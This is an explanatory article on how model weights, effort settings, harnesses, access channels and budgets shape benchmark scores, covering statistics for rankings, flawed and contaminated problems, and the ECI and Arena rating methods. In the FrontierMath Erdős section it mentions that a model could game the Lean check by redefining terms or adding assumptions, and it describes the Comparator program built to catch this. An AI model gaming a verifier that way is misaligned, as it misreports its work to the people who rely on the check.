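# Comparing the capability of AI model variants on hard tasks, and how the access channel changes the result

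## What is being compared: models, variants and access channels

In November 2026, OpenAI's language model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The same model scored 70.3% with a different setup around it (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

AI companies usually release a model in several sizes, let customers choose how long it reasons, and sell access through several products. Companies, research groups and independent testers score these versions on hard problems in mathematics, science and programming, and publish rankings. Testers always reach a model through some software, which also affects the score, so the rankings don't measure the model alone.

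### Weights, variants and settings

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, its weights. During training a computer adjusts these numbers over and over, at first so that the model predicts text better, and later so that it gives useful answers and solves problems. After that they normally stay fixed. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, units of about a word or part of one. For any sequence of tokens, the weights *w* determine a probability for each possible next token:

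P_w(next token | all tokens so far)

Software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the calculation again, until the answer is complete. At a temperature setting of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings it picks less likely ones more often. So a product that doesn't change the weights can change an answer only by putting something else into the sequence, letting the sequence grow longer, or picking tokens differently.

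A variant is a version of a model that a company offers, or a tester tests, under its own name or setting. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in two variants, Astra and Sol. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, while Sol costs $2 and $10 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). A hard problem that takes 50,000 output tokens therefore costs about $2.00 with Astra and $0.50 with Sol.

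A model's name does not reliably identify its weights. Sol was the top model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family in July 2026, but in GPT-6.2 it is the cheaper of two variants. The table in *Results*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, lists both GPT-6.2 variants in a single row with one score per test. The same table lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, twice. The September entry scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of static puzzles, and the October entry, which has a date added to the name, scored 78.1%. The names don't show whether new weights or something else produced the 5.2-point increase.

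Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so users can also change them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. To fit the model onto limited hardware, Frieder removed parts of it and stored many of the remaining weights in only three bits each. Some submissions also used weights that had been trained further. The name "Qwen3.8-Flash-Next" therefore describes the starting model better than it describes the versions that were tested.

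Many current models write out their working before they answer, often where the user cannot see it. The reasoning effort setting adjusts how many tokens they use for this. It doesn't change a model's weights, but it can change how models rank. For example, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests when run at "max" effort, but only ties with its competitors at "xhigh".

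An effort setting is a request to the model, while a budget is a hard limit on the tokens, money, time or attempts a system may use. For example, Frieder's system had twelve hours on four modest graphics processors for ARC-AGI-2.

These choices multiply. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 in two products (Work, for general tasks, and Codex, for programming), as three models (Sol, Terra and Luna), at six effort levels (Light, Medium, High, Extra High, Max and Ultra) and at two speeds (Standard and Fast):

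2 products × 3 models × 6 effort levels × 2 speeds = 72 configurations

The three model names probably stand for three sets of weights, in which case each set came in 24 configurations. That count covers only OpenAI's own two products, not programs that other companies built on the same models. GPT-5.6 has no single level of capability across these configurations, because the smallest model at a high effort level may well outperform the largest at a low one, and for less money.

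### Harnesses and access channels

The software around a model is its harness, which some writers call a scaffold. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines the harness as the software that controls which tools the model can use, what information carries over between requests, and how to manage the model's context, which is the text available to it at a given moment. The harness usually also determines when the work is finished.

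An access channel is the way someone reaches a model. The simplest is an API, a programming interface that lets software send requests to the model and receive its output. A chat app such as ChatGPT adds a conversation window, along with instructions and tools chosen by the company. A coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code connects a model to a harness that can read and edit files and run commands on a computer. People also use coding agents for many tasks besides programming.

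Models and harnesses are separable. OpenAI promised access to an earlier model through ChatGPT, the API and Amazon's cloud service in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Devin, another company's coding agent, also used that model in its own harness. Frieder did the reverse, running a Chinese open model inside OpenAI's Codex software.

### One question by three routes

TheoPhysEval is a set of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) reproduces one of them, which concerns one-dimensional systems of fermions, the class of particles that includes electrons. The solver has to construct a family of such systems with two adjustable parameters, give the "central charge" (a number that characterises the theory) at one special point of the family, and say what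 happens to that point under small disturbances.

Suppose a physicist sends this question by a bare API call. The request contains the model's name, the question and perhaps an effort level and a limit on output length. The server marks where the user's message begins and ends, converts the text to tokens and runs the model. The model receives almost nothing except the question. It can't look anything up or run a calculation unless the physicist's own software supplies the tools, so it must answer from its weights and whatever reasoning it writes down. A follow-up request doesn't include the earlier exchange unless the software resends it or tells the server to restore it.

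Even a bare call to a model requires choosing a prompt and a temperature. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many tests itself, compared four public programs that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. One program tells the model to think step by step, while another only specifies the form of the final answer. Two of them add a system message (standing instructions ahead of the user's text) for at least some models, saying roughly that the model is a helpful assistant. The default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one open model, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, chance alone could produce that spread, so the wording probably matters little on simple tests with current reasoning models. Epoch AI found much larger effects when the model had tools and many steps to take.

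When the physicist types the same words into a chat app, the app combines them with other text, and the physicist sees little of this process and controls even less of it. The app usually puts its own system message first, which may give the date, set a tone and describe the available tools. It may add notes about the user from earlier conversations, and it includes what the user and the model have already written in the current one. If the physicist worked on a related problem with different sign conventions earlier in the same conversation, those conventions are in the model's input too. The app may also let the model search the web or run code, and the results are added to the input before the final answer. As the conversation grows, the app has to select what to keep. ChatGPT retains the model's earlier private reasoning and summarises a conversation that gets too long, according to OpenAI's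 *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

A coding agent's harness sends the model the question together with working instructions, a description of each tool and often some information about the folder in which the agent is running. The model may first output a command instead of an answer, such as a search for papers on the construction named in the question. The harness runs the command, appends the result to the sequence and calls the model again. The model might then write a script that builds the system numerically and estimates the central charge. If the estimate disagrees with the analytical derivation, the model can go back and look for the mistake. After thirty such rounds, the original question is a small part of the model's input, and most of the rest is the model's own earlier work and tool results.

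GPT-6 Astra was tested on TheoPhysEval by this last route. Running in Codex with literature search and scripts, it gave the correct final answer to 98% of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under $3 each. Because this result is for Astra, Codex and the tools together, it doesn't show how many problems Astra would solve from a bare call, without papers to consult or scripts to check its numbers.

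### What a score describes

A score therefore describes a whole configuration:

score = f(weights, effort, harness, channel, budget)

A claim about the model alone is a claim about the first item on that list, and it needs an argument that the other four did not produce the difference. The figures from the opening example show what can go wrong. Faisal gives 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 under the standard setup, the one in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. Anybody who set Astra's better-known 100% beside Fable's 81.2% would see Astra ahead by 18.8 points. But the two scores come from different setups, and the gap splits into two parts:

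100 − 81.2 = (100 − 70.3) + (70.3 − 81.2) = 29.7 − 10.9

The 29.7 points are the difference between Astra's scores under two setups, so they measure the effect of the setup. The remaining −10.9 points are the difference between the two models under the same setup, where Astra scores lower. This second figure holds only for that setup, because a harness may help one model more than another (an interaction effect). If it does, the size of the gap between the models, or even which one scores higher, depends on the harness used.

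Companies often change several components at once, for ordinary commercial reasons. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it also updated the Codex harness, and reported that tasks on a web-browsing test took a little over half as long as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers get the whole improvement whichever change caused it, but the figure is of little use for judging how much better the new weights are without a third run that pairs the old model with the new harness or the new model with the old one.

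### Three questions behind one ranking

People who argue about which model is best are often asking different questions. One is which weights are the most capable. The natural way to answer it is to hold everything else fixed, which is the purpose of the standard harness described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Epoch AI also thinks a standardised harness is usually enough for comparing models. OpenAI objects that a generic harness may leave out features a model relied on throughout its training, so the same conditions may not suit every model equally well. This objection has some merit, but Epoch AI points out that someone who builds a harness for each model can end up tuning it to the test, and the score then partly reflects the builder's effort. Weights need software to run them, so any ranking of their capability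 depends on the conditions in which they were tested.

Someone else may want to know which product serves a given user best. That comparison should include the harness, because the user gets it along with the model. It should also include price, speed and how well the system understands vague requests. Mowshowitz judges that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants, and reports that feedback on it has mostly been negative. A mathematician with a precisely stated problem could reasonably pick Astra, while an office manager picks a model that scores lower. OpenAI advises comparing models with the settings that ChatGPT and Codex use. This is sound advice for customers of those products, though it also favours OpenAI's scores.

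Elicitation is the work of finding out the most that anyone can get out of a model. It permits things that would be unfair in a ranking, such as a purpose-built harness, a larger budget or repeated attempts. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing its weights. As part of their procedure, they took every game that scored below 80, reran it at a higher effort level and kept the better result. That is a sensible way to look for the best score Sol can reach, but a poor way to compare it with a model that had one try. A successful attempt at elicitation shows that the weights can support the result, given enough help, but a failed attempt doesn't show that they can't, because a better harness might still succeed.

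Buyers mostly need to know how products compare, and researchers who track progress mostly need to know how the underlying weights compare. Safety evaluators, and the governments that rely on their findings, most need to know the most a model can do, because a dangerous ability that doesn't appear in a weak setup may appear when a determined user builds a stronger one.

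## Scoring variants on hard problems: tests, checking and error bars

To rank strong models, a tester needs hard problems that the models haven't seen, enough of them that the order isn't down to luck, a reliable way to mark the answers, and the same limits for every system. Good hard problems are scarce, so the hardest tests tend to be short, and their rankings are less certain than they look from the percentages.

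### Problems and marking

Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a typical hard test, has 338 problems that mathematicians wrote for it. Epoch AI keeps all but twelve private so that the answers stay out of training data. The 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and the 43 in Tier 4 are at research level. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

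The model can reason and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. A script compares the result with the stored answer and awards one point or none. The model has a budget of 1,000,000 tokens per problem, and the harness forces it to answer at 660,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025 because newer models kept running out. Epoch AI then reran only some recent strong models, so the other scores from before that date effectively come from a different test.

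Comparing final answers is quick and objective, but it doesn't check the reasoning. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that models solved two problems by the mathematician Jay Pantone using numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended.

Programming benchmarks usually score a solution by running it against a test suite, a set of small programs that call the submitted code and compare what it returns with what it should return. SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI uses to measure how well models fix reported bugs in real software, works this way. A suite covers only the cases its writers thought of, so it can pass a wrong program or fail a correct one that works in an unexpected way.

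Unsolved problems have no stored answer to compare with. For some, a computer can check a proposed solution, such as a graph or a polynomial that is hard to find but easy to test. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a collection of open problems built around such checking programs. But most open problems call for a general proof. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can be used to check these proofs. A person or a model writes the statement and every step of the proof in Lean, and a small trusted program, the kernel, confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones.

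### FrontierMath Erdős

By August 2026, AI companies and their users had announced solutions to several well-known open problems. In a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao listed four weaknesses in this kind of evidence. People announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows how many problems a model tried. They often leave out the number of attempts and the cost of the computing. The users are often skilled mathematicians, and nobody can tell how much they steered the search without seeing their prompts. Much of a solution may also already exist in the literature, and therefore in the model's training data.

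*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) adds a fifth weakness, that nobody systematically runs different models on the same problems. This weakness matters most for rankings, because a company can announce a remarkable proof without anyone learning whether a competitor's model would have found it too.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 covers 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. That is a success rate of 9%, or 6% without the special cases and other partial results. Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results. OpenAI had withdrawn three other proofs and repaired fourteen within days, and it published the prompts for only ten. The release mostly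 addresses Tao's first two complaints, but hardly addresses the third. It also contains no run of another company's model on the same 4,000 problems, so it can't be used to rank models.

Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, measures models' success rate on open problems from Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who posed more than a thousand. Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues them, picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026, based on their interest and apparent difficulty. A human solution to any of the 68 would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom admits that the choice is subjective, but it was fixed before any model was scored, so the success rate has a proper denominator.

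Each model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It works alone in a published harness with a command line, mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A model could cheat, for instance by redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial or by adding the result as an assumption. A program called Comparator therefore compares the statement and all the definitions behind it with a trusted copy, rejects extra assumptions and replays the whole proof through Lean's kernel. Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture, so a mathematician has to do that. Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that AI had translated into Lean, and the other 50 came from an existing library.

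A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. Disproving one about colouring infinite graphs cost $218, and proving one about the prime factors of sums cost $247. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none.

The budget affected this result. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the harness charged for its tokens at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half the real ones. Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. In the same run, Astra also disproved a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem, but the true cost was $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it and the score is 2 rather than 3. They also note that Astra used the incorrect budget display to pace its work, and might have worked differently with the right figures.

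A model can also find a correct argument and still fail if it runs out of money while formalising it. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics but 1.2 million lines in Lean, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of those lines were needed to derive a known theorem that Lean's library lacked.

The 3% result also applies only to a single point in time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from OpenAI's October release.

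### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A test separates two systems only if one of them solves problems that the other misses. The table shows four models' results on three tests. The first two columns come from OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, and the third from Adamczewski and Bloom.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 97.6% | 3% |
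| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 87.8% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 87.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 83.0% | 0% |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, all four models score within 3.4 points of each other, or about seven questions. Astra's score on Tier 4, which OpenAI rounds to 98%, is consistent with 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems, so even a far stronger model could beat it by only one problem. This ceiling effect appeared quickly, since the record on the first version of Tier 4 was 31% in January 2026.

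Three of these models have the same score on the Erdős set for the opposite reason, which is that the problems are too hard for them (a floor effect). A model gets a zero whether it was nowhere near a proof or a day's work away from one. So the 0% for both Sol and Fable 5.1 is no evidence that they are equally good at mathematics. A test separates models best when they solve about half of it, and models improve so fast that few tests stay in that range for long.

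### Standard errors and paired comparisons

Even a test of the right difficulty is only a sample. If a system solves a share *p* of *n* problems, and the problems are independent of each other, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured share and the share the system would solve over a very large number of similar problems. For Astra on the Erdős set, which it scored 2.9% on, the standard error is √(0.029 × 0.971/68) = 0.020, or 2.0 points. Epoch AI's error bars extend one standard error on each side of the score. A bar of that length contains the true value about two-thirds of the time, and doubling it raises this to about 95%.

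For a score of zero, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty. It is better to calculate which long-run success rates could easily produce a zero. A system that solves 2.9% of such problems in the long run, Astra's measured rate, would still score 0 out of 68 about 13% of the time (0.971⁶⁸). A system with a long-run rate of 4.3% would do so about 5% of the time.

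All five models attempted the same 68 conjectures, so any two can be compared more sharply with McNemar's test. The test uses only the problems that exactly one of the two systems solved, because the rest don't favour either system. The first system alone solved *b* problems, and the second alone solved *c*. If the systems are equally good, each of these *b + c* problems is like a fair coin toss. With large counts, statisticians calculate (b − c)²/(b + c) and treat the difference as significant at the usual 5% level if the result exceeds 3.84. With small counts, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probabilities directly.

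For Astra against any one of the other four models, *b* is 2 and *c* is 0. Two equally good systems that disagree on two problems will produce a 2–0 split, one way or the other, half the time, so this result is no basis for a ranking. A 5–0 split would still happen by chance one time in 16, and the split would have to reach 6–0 (one in 32) to pass the 5% threshold.

The larger gap on Tier 4 doesn't pass either. Fable 5.1's 87.8% fits 36 of 41, so Astra leads by four problems. If Fable 5.1 solved nothing that Astra missed, the split is 4–0, and chance alone would produce a split this lopsided one time in eight. OpenAI also reports each model's best score at any effort level. Taking the best of several runs raises a score by luck alone, and more so for a model with more runs.

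Repeated attempts show that Astra's two successes in the 2–0 result were not lucky runs. Adamczewski and Bloom ran Astra again on many of the conjectures, with larger budgets and some changes to the harness. It resolved the graph-colouring conjecture in all six attempts and the prime-factor conjecture in all four, every time for less than $300. But the other models had only one attempt each, and one attempt can miss a problem the model can solve. Astra resolved two further conjectures in only one attempt out of three. Astra is probably the strongest of the five on these problems, but the benchmark scores alone don't establish it.

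### How many problems a ranking needs

Suppose one system truly solves 50% of a certain kind of problem and another solves 55%. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If each system gets its own separate set of problems, the number needed in each set is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/d²

Here *d* is the difference, 0.05, and the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The result is 7.84 × 0.4975/0.0025, or about 1,560 problems per system.

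If both systems attempt the same problems, the number depends on *D*, the share of problems that exactly one of them solves:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − d²)/d²

The tester needs about 620 problems if the systems disagree on 20% of them, and about 310 if they disagree on 10%. Pairing helps because most of the luck in a score comes from which problems are on the test, and that luck affects two systems similarly if they find the same problems hard. If their successes were unrelated, *D* would be 50% and the second formula would give 1,560 again.

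All 338 FrontierMath problems would be enough only in the 10% case. With 68 problems and 20% disagreement, the smallest difference a tester can reliably detect is about 14 points. Testers need fewer problems when scores are near zero, because scores vary less there, but telling 3% from 8% still takes about 320 problems per system if each system gets a different set.

These calculations treat the problems as independent, which is often too optimistic. Seven of the 68 Erdős conjectures are about Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), and one new idea could conceivably settle several of them. If a group of *m* related problems has correlation *ρ* between its results, the test is only as informative as a smaller test of

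n_eff = n²/(n + ρ·m(m − 1))

independent problems. A correlation of 0.2 among the Sidon problems would reduce 68 to about 61. If all seven always stood or fell together, the figure would be 42, a surprisingly large loss from a tenth of the test. Bloom thinks it unlikely that one idea would settle all seven. Three other entries are certainly linked, though. They are rival answers, 5, 6 and 7, to a single question about colouring the plane, so a proof of any one of them settles all three.

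Repeated runs reduce a different part of the uncertainty. GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 Tier 4 problems in each of two runs (one of them through the web app), but not the same six, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* counts eight problems solved at least once. Four problems were therefore solved both times and four only once. With *K* runs per problem, the standard error is

SE = √([V + W/K]/n)

where *V* measures how much the success rate varies from problem to problem, and *W* how much the result on one problem varies from run to run. The overlap between the two runs gives rough estimates of 0.068 for *V* and 0.042 for *W*. One run then has a standard error of 4.8 points, two runs have 4.3, and an unlimited number would still have 3.8. After a few runs, only more problems make the score much more precise.

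None of these error bars cover differences in setup. Epoch AI ran the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond 16 times and measured an average of 55%, with an error of 3 points, while the published claim was 65%. Epoch AI attributes the gap to evaluation settings, so more runs under its own settings wouldn't have closed it.

### Flawed problems

Scoring against stored answers works only if those answers are right. Epoch AI's early second reviews of a random sample of FrontierMath problems found errors in about 1 in 20. In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected two of the 48 Tier 4 problems, one with a faulty grader and one with a faulty statement. GPT-5.2 gained two problems at high effort and one at the higher "xhigh" setting. Each problem is worth 2.1 percentage points, so the corrections raised the high-effort score by 2.1 points more than the xhigh score.

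Then an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The second version appeared in June and addressed errors in 42% of problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected twelve of the original 50 problems and removed seven. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes scores on the new version as showing a significant increase in mathematical ability, with Claude Fable 5 in first place. The corrections did not change any model's weights, so some of the apparent weakness before June came from errors in the test.

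The errors also cast doubt on conclusions drawn from the old version. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled every run of every model it had and found that together they had solved 57% of the problems. It estimated that the total would stay below 70% even with unlimited runs. The later corrections affected 42% of the problems, leaving 58% unaffected, which is close to the 57% solved. The match may be partly coincidence, since a model can sometimes get credit on a flawed problem, but wrong answer keys probably caused at least part of the limit.

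### Problems that a model may have seen

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the first version of Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI held back the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should do better on the 28. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%), and Epoch AI concluded that there was no evidence of overfitting. The result counts against simple memorisation, but the 20 may just be easier. Scores from another company's model on the same two groups would help to check this. GPT-5 Pro also did better on the 20, solving 5 of them and 3 of the 28. The check no longer works for a model that solves 40 of 41, since it gets nearly everything right in both groups.

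Another way to check for contamination is to build a newer test of the same kind. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models had seen these vulnerabilities in training, so it built a version using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100% on the original to 39.0% on the newer version, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. Astra's lead over Sol grew from 21.5 to 33.5 points on the newer version, where Astra no longer had the maximum score.

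The Erdős conjectures were initially free of this problem because none had been solved in August 2026, but each new solution can now enter the training data of later models. Epoch AI therefore drops the conjectures that were solved before a model's training data ends and compares all models on the rest. If a future model's data includes everything up to the end of October 2026, 51 of the 68 conjectures remain. The remaining test is also harder, because the filter removes only conjectures that someone has solved. Both of Astra's successes are among the 17 removed, so its benchmark score on the remaining 51 is zero.

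## Turning many scores or votes into one ranking

No model has taken every test, and each test separates only the models near its level of difficulty. To rank models across many tests, statisticians estimate a single capability number for each model. They can estimate it from benchmark scores or from votes in which people compare two models' answers, and the mathematics is nearly the same.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

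The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from dozens of benchmarks. It borrows from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the original method, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current one. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

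expected score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The function σ converts any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. For example, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems that a model solves by writing code) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model must gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

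The formula contains only the difference between *C* and *D*, so adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would also leave them unchanged. The scale therefore needs two fixed points, as the Celsius scale does, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress at that rate.

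The index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. A complete table would have 15,576 scores, but many are missing. Epoch AI fits the index to the existing scores without estimating the missing ones, and models that took several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. If the models that score 50% on one test score 10% on another, the second test must be harder, and the fit accounts for that when it rates a model that took only the second. The current version leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

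Before the fit, Epoch AI also rescales scores on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero, and on flawed tests so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. For example, errors affected 40% of the problems in the old FrontierMath Tier 4, so a raw score of 31% becomes about 52%. If a model has several scores on one benchmark, from different effort levels or hosting companies, Epoch AI takes the highest. An ECI value therefore reflects a model's best known configuration on each benchmark, which may differ between benchmarks.

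Suppose that Model A scores 60% on WeirdML and 70% on ARC-AGI, and Model B scores 70% and 60%. Solving the formula for *C* shows what capability a single score *s* implies:

C = D + ln(s/(1 − s))/α

Model B's 70% on WeirdML implies a capability of 145.4 + 0.847/0.08 = 156.0, while its 60% on ARC-AGI implies 145.4 + 0.405/0.21 = 147.3. No single value of *C* can produce both scores, so the last column of the table gives the value with the smallest total squared error, taking the difficulties and slopes as known.

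| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI | Average score | C from WeirdML | C from ARC-AGI | C from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 70% | 65% | 150.5 | 149.4 | 149.6 |
| Model B | 70% | 60% | 65% | 156.0 | 147.3 | 148.5 |

The two models have the same average score, but Model A comes out 1.1 points ahead because ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. At a capability of 156.0, Model B should score 90% on ARC-AGI, far from its actual 60%. At 147.3, it should score 54% on WeirdML, which is closer to its actual 70%. The compromise is therefore close to the ARC-AGI value. The real fit does the same for all models at once, and estimates the difficulties and slopes along with the capabilities.

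A benchmark's influence also depends on how capable the models are. A comment on *A benchmark is a sensor* points to a standard tool for this, the item information curve, which shows how precisely a test measures at each level of ability. If two benchmarks are equally noisy, the information each gives is roughly proportional to

α² × p(1 − p)

where *p* is the expected score. For a model at 145.4, ARC-AGI is about seven times as informative as WeirdML. For a model at 174, the expected scores are 99.8% on ARC-AGI and 91% on WeirdML, and now WeirdML is about five times as informative. So the weights in the index shift as models improve, without anyone deciding to change them.

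### Uncertainty in the index

In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it calculates the uncertainty, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The software now starts from very broad assumptions and generates thousands of combinations of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, with combinations that fit the scores well appearing more often. A model's ECI is its average capability across these combinations, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The two anchor models have no interval because Epoch AI fixes their values. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

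To judge whether one model is better than another, one can count how often its capability is higher across the same combinations. Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A plain list of ranks would not show that the evidence for placing GPT-6 Astra above Claude Opus 5.5 is weak.

These probabilities depend on technical choices, such as how Epoch AI handles perfect scores. No finite capability gives an expected score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI changes every perfect score to 99.9% before the fit. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.99% would correspond to 44 points above it. Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects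 the results. It matters most for the strongest models, because they get most of the perfect scores.

### Votes between pairs of answers

Some comparisons don't produce a score between 0 and 1. On Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, users see two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Epoch AI leaves such rankings out of the ECI because their ratings have no minimum or maximum.

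Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength *β*. The probability that A's answer beats B's is

P(A beats B) = e^(β_A)/(e^(β_A) + e^(β_B)) = σ(β_A − β_B)

This is the ECI formula with a slope of 1 and an opponent in place of a benchmark. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Common opponents make it possible to compare models that were never paired directly. If A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), so A should beat C in 69%. This works only if a single number describes each model's strength well. The prediction fails if C is unusually good at the kind of prompt where A is weak.

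To make the numbers look like chess ratings, Arena multiplies the strengths by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adds a constant. The expected win rate then follows from the difference between two ratings *R*:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

| Rating gap | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

Gaps at the top of such rankings often look larger than they are. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads a human-graded test of interactive 3D scenes with a rating of 1318, against 1271 for Claude Fable 5.2. If those ratings follow the usual 400-point scale, graders would prefer Astra's scene to Fable's about 57% of the time.

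Votes measure what people prefer, and on hard tasks that can differ a lot from what is correct. Most people can tell which of two 3D scenes looks better, but few can find the false step in a ten-page proof. Voters also tend to like long answers with headings, bold text and lists. In August 2024 Arena's operators added a correction for this. In simplified form, with length as the only feature, the model becomes

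P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ(L_A − L_B)/(L_A + L_B))

Here *L* is the length of an answer and *γ* measures how much voters favour length. The computer estimates *γ* and the models' strengths together from the votes. Suppose two models are equally good, but A's answers are typically twice as long as B's, and *γ* is 1. The length term is then 1/3, so A wins 58% of the votes. Without the correction, A would be rated 58 points above B instead of equal to it. When the operators first applied the correction, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

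The correction can separate length from quality only if answer lengths vary from prompt to prompt. It also underrates the model when a longer answer is better because it covers something the shorter one left out.

### Private variants on Arena

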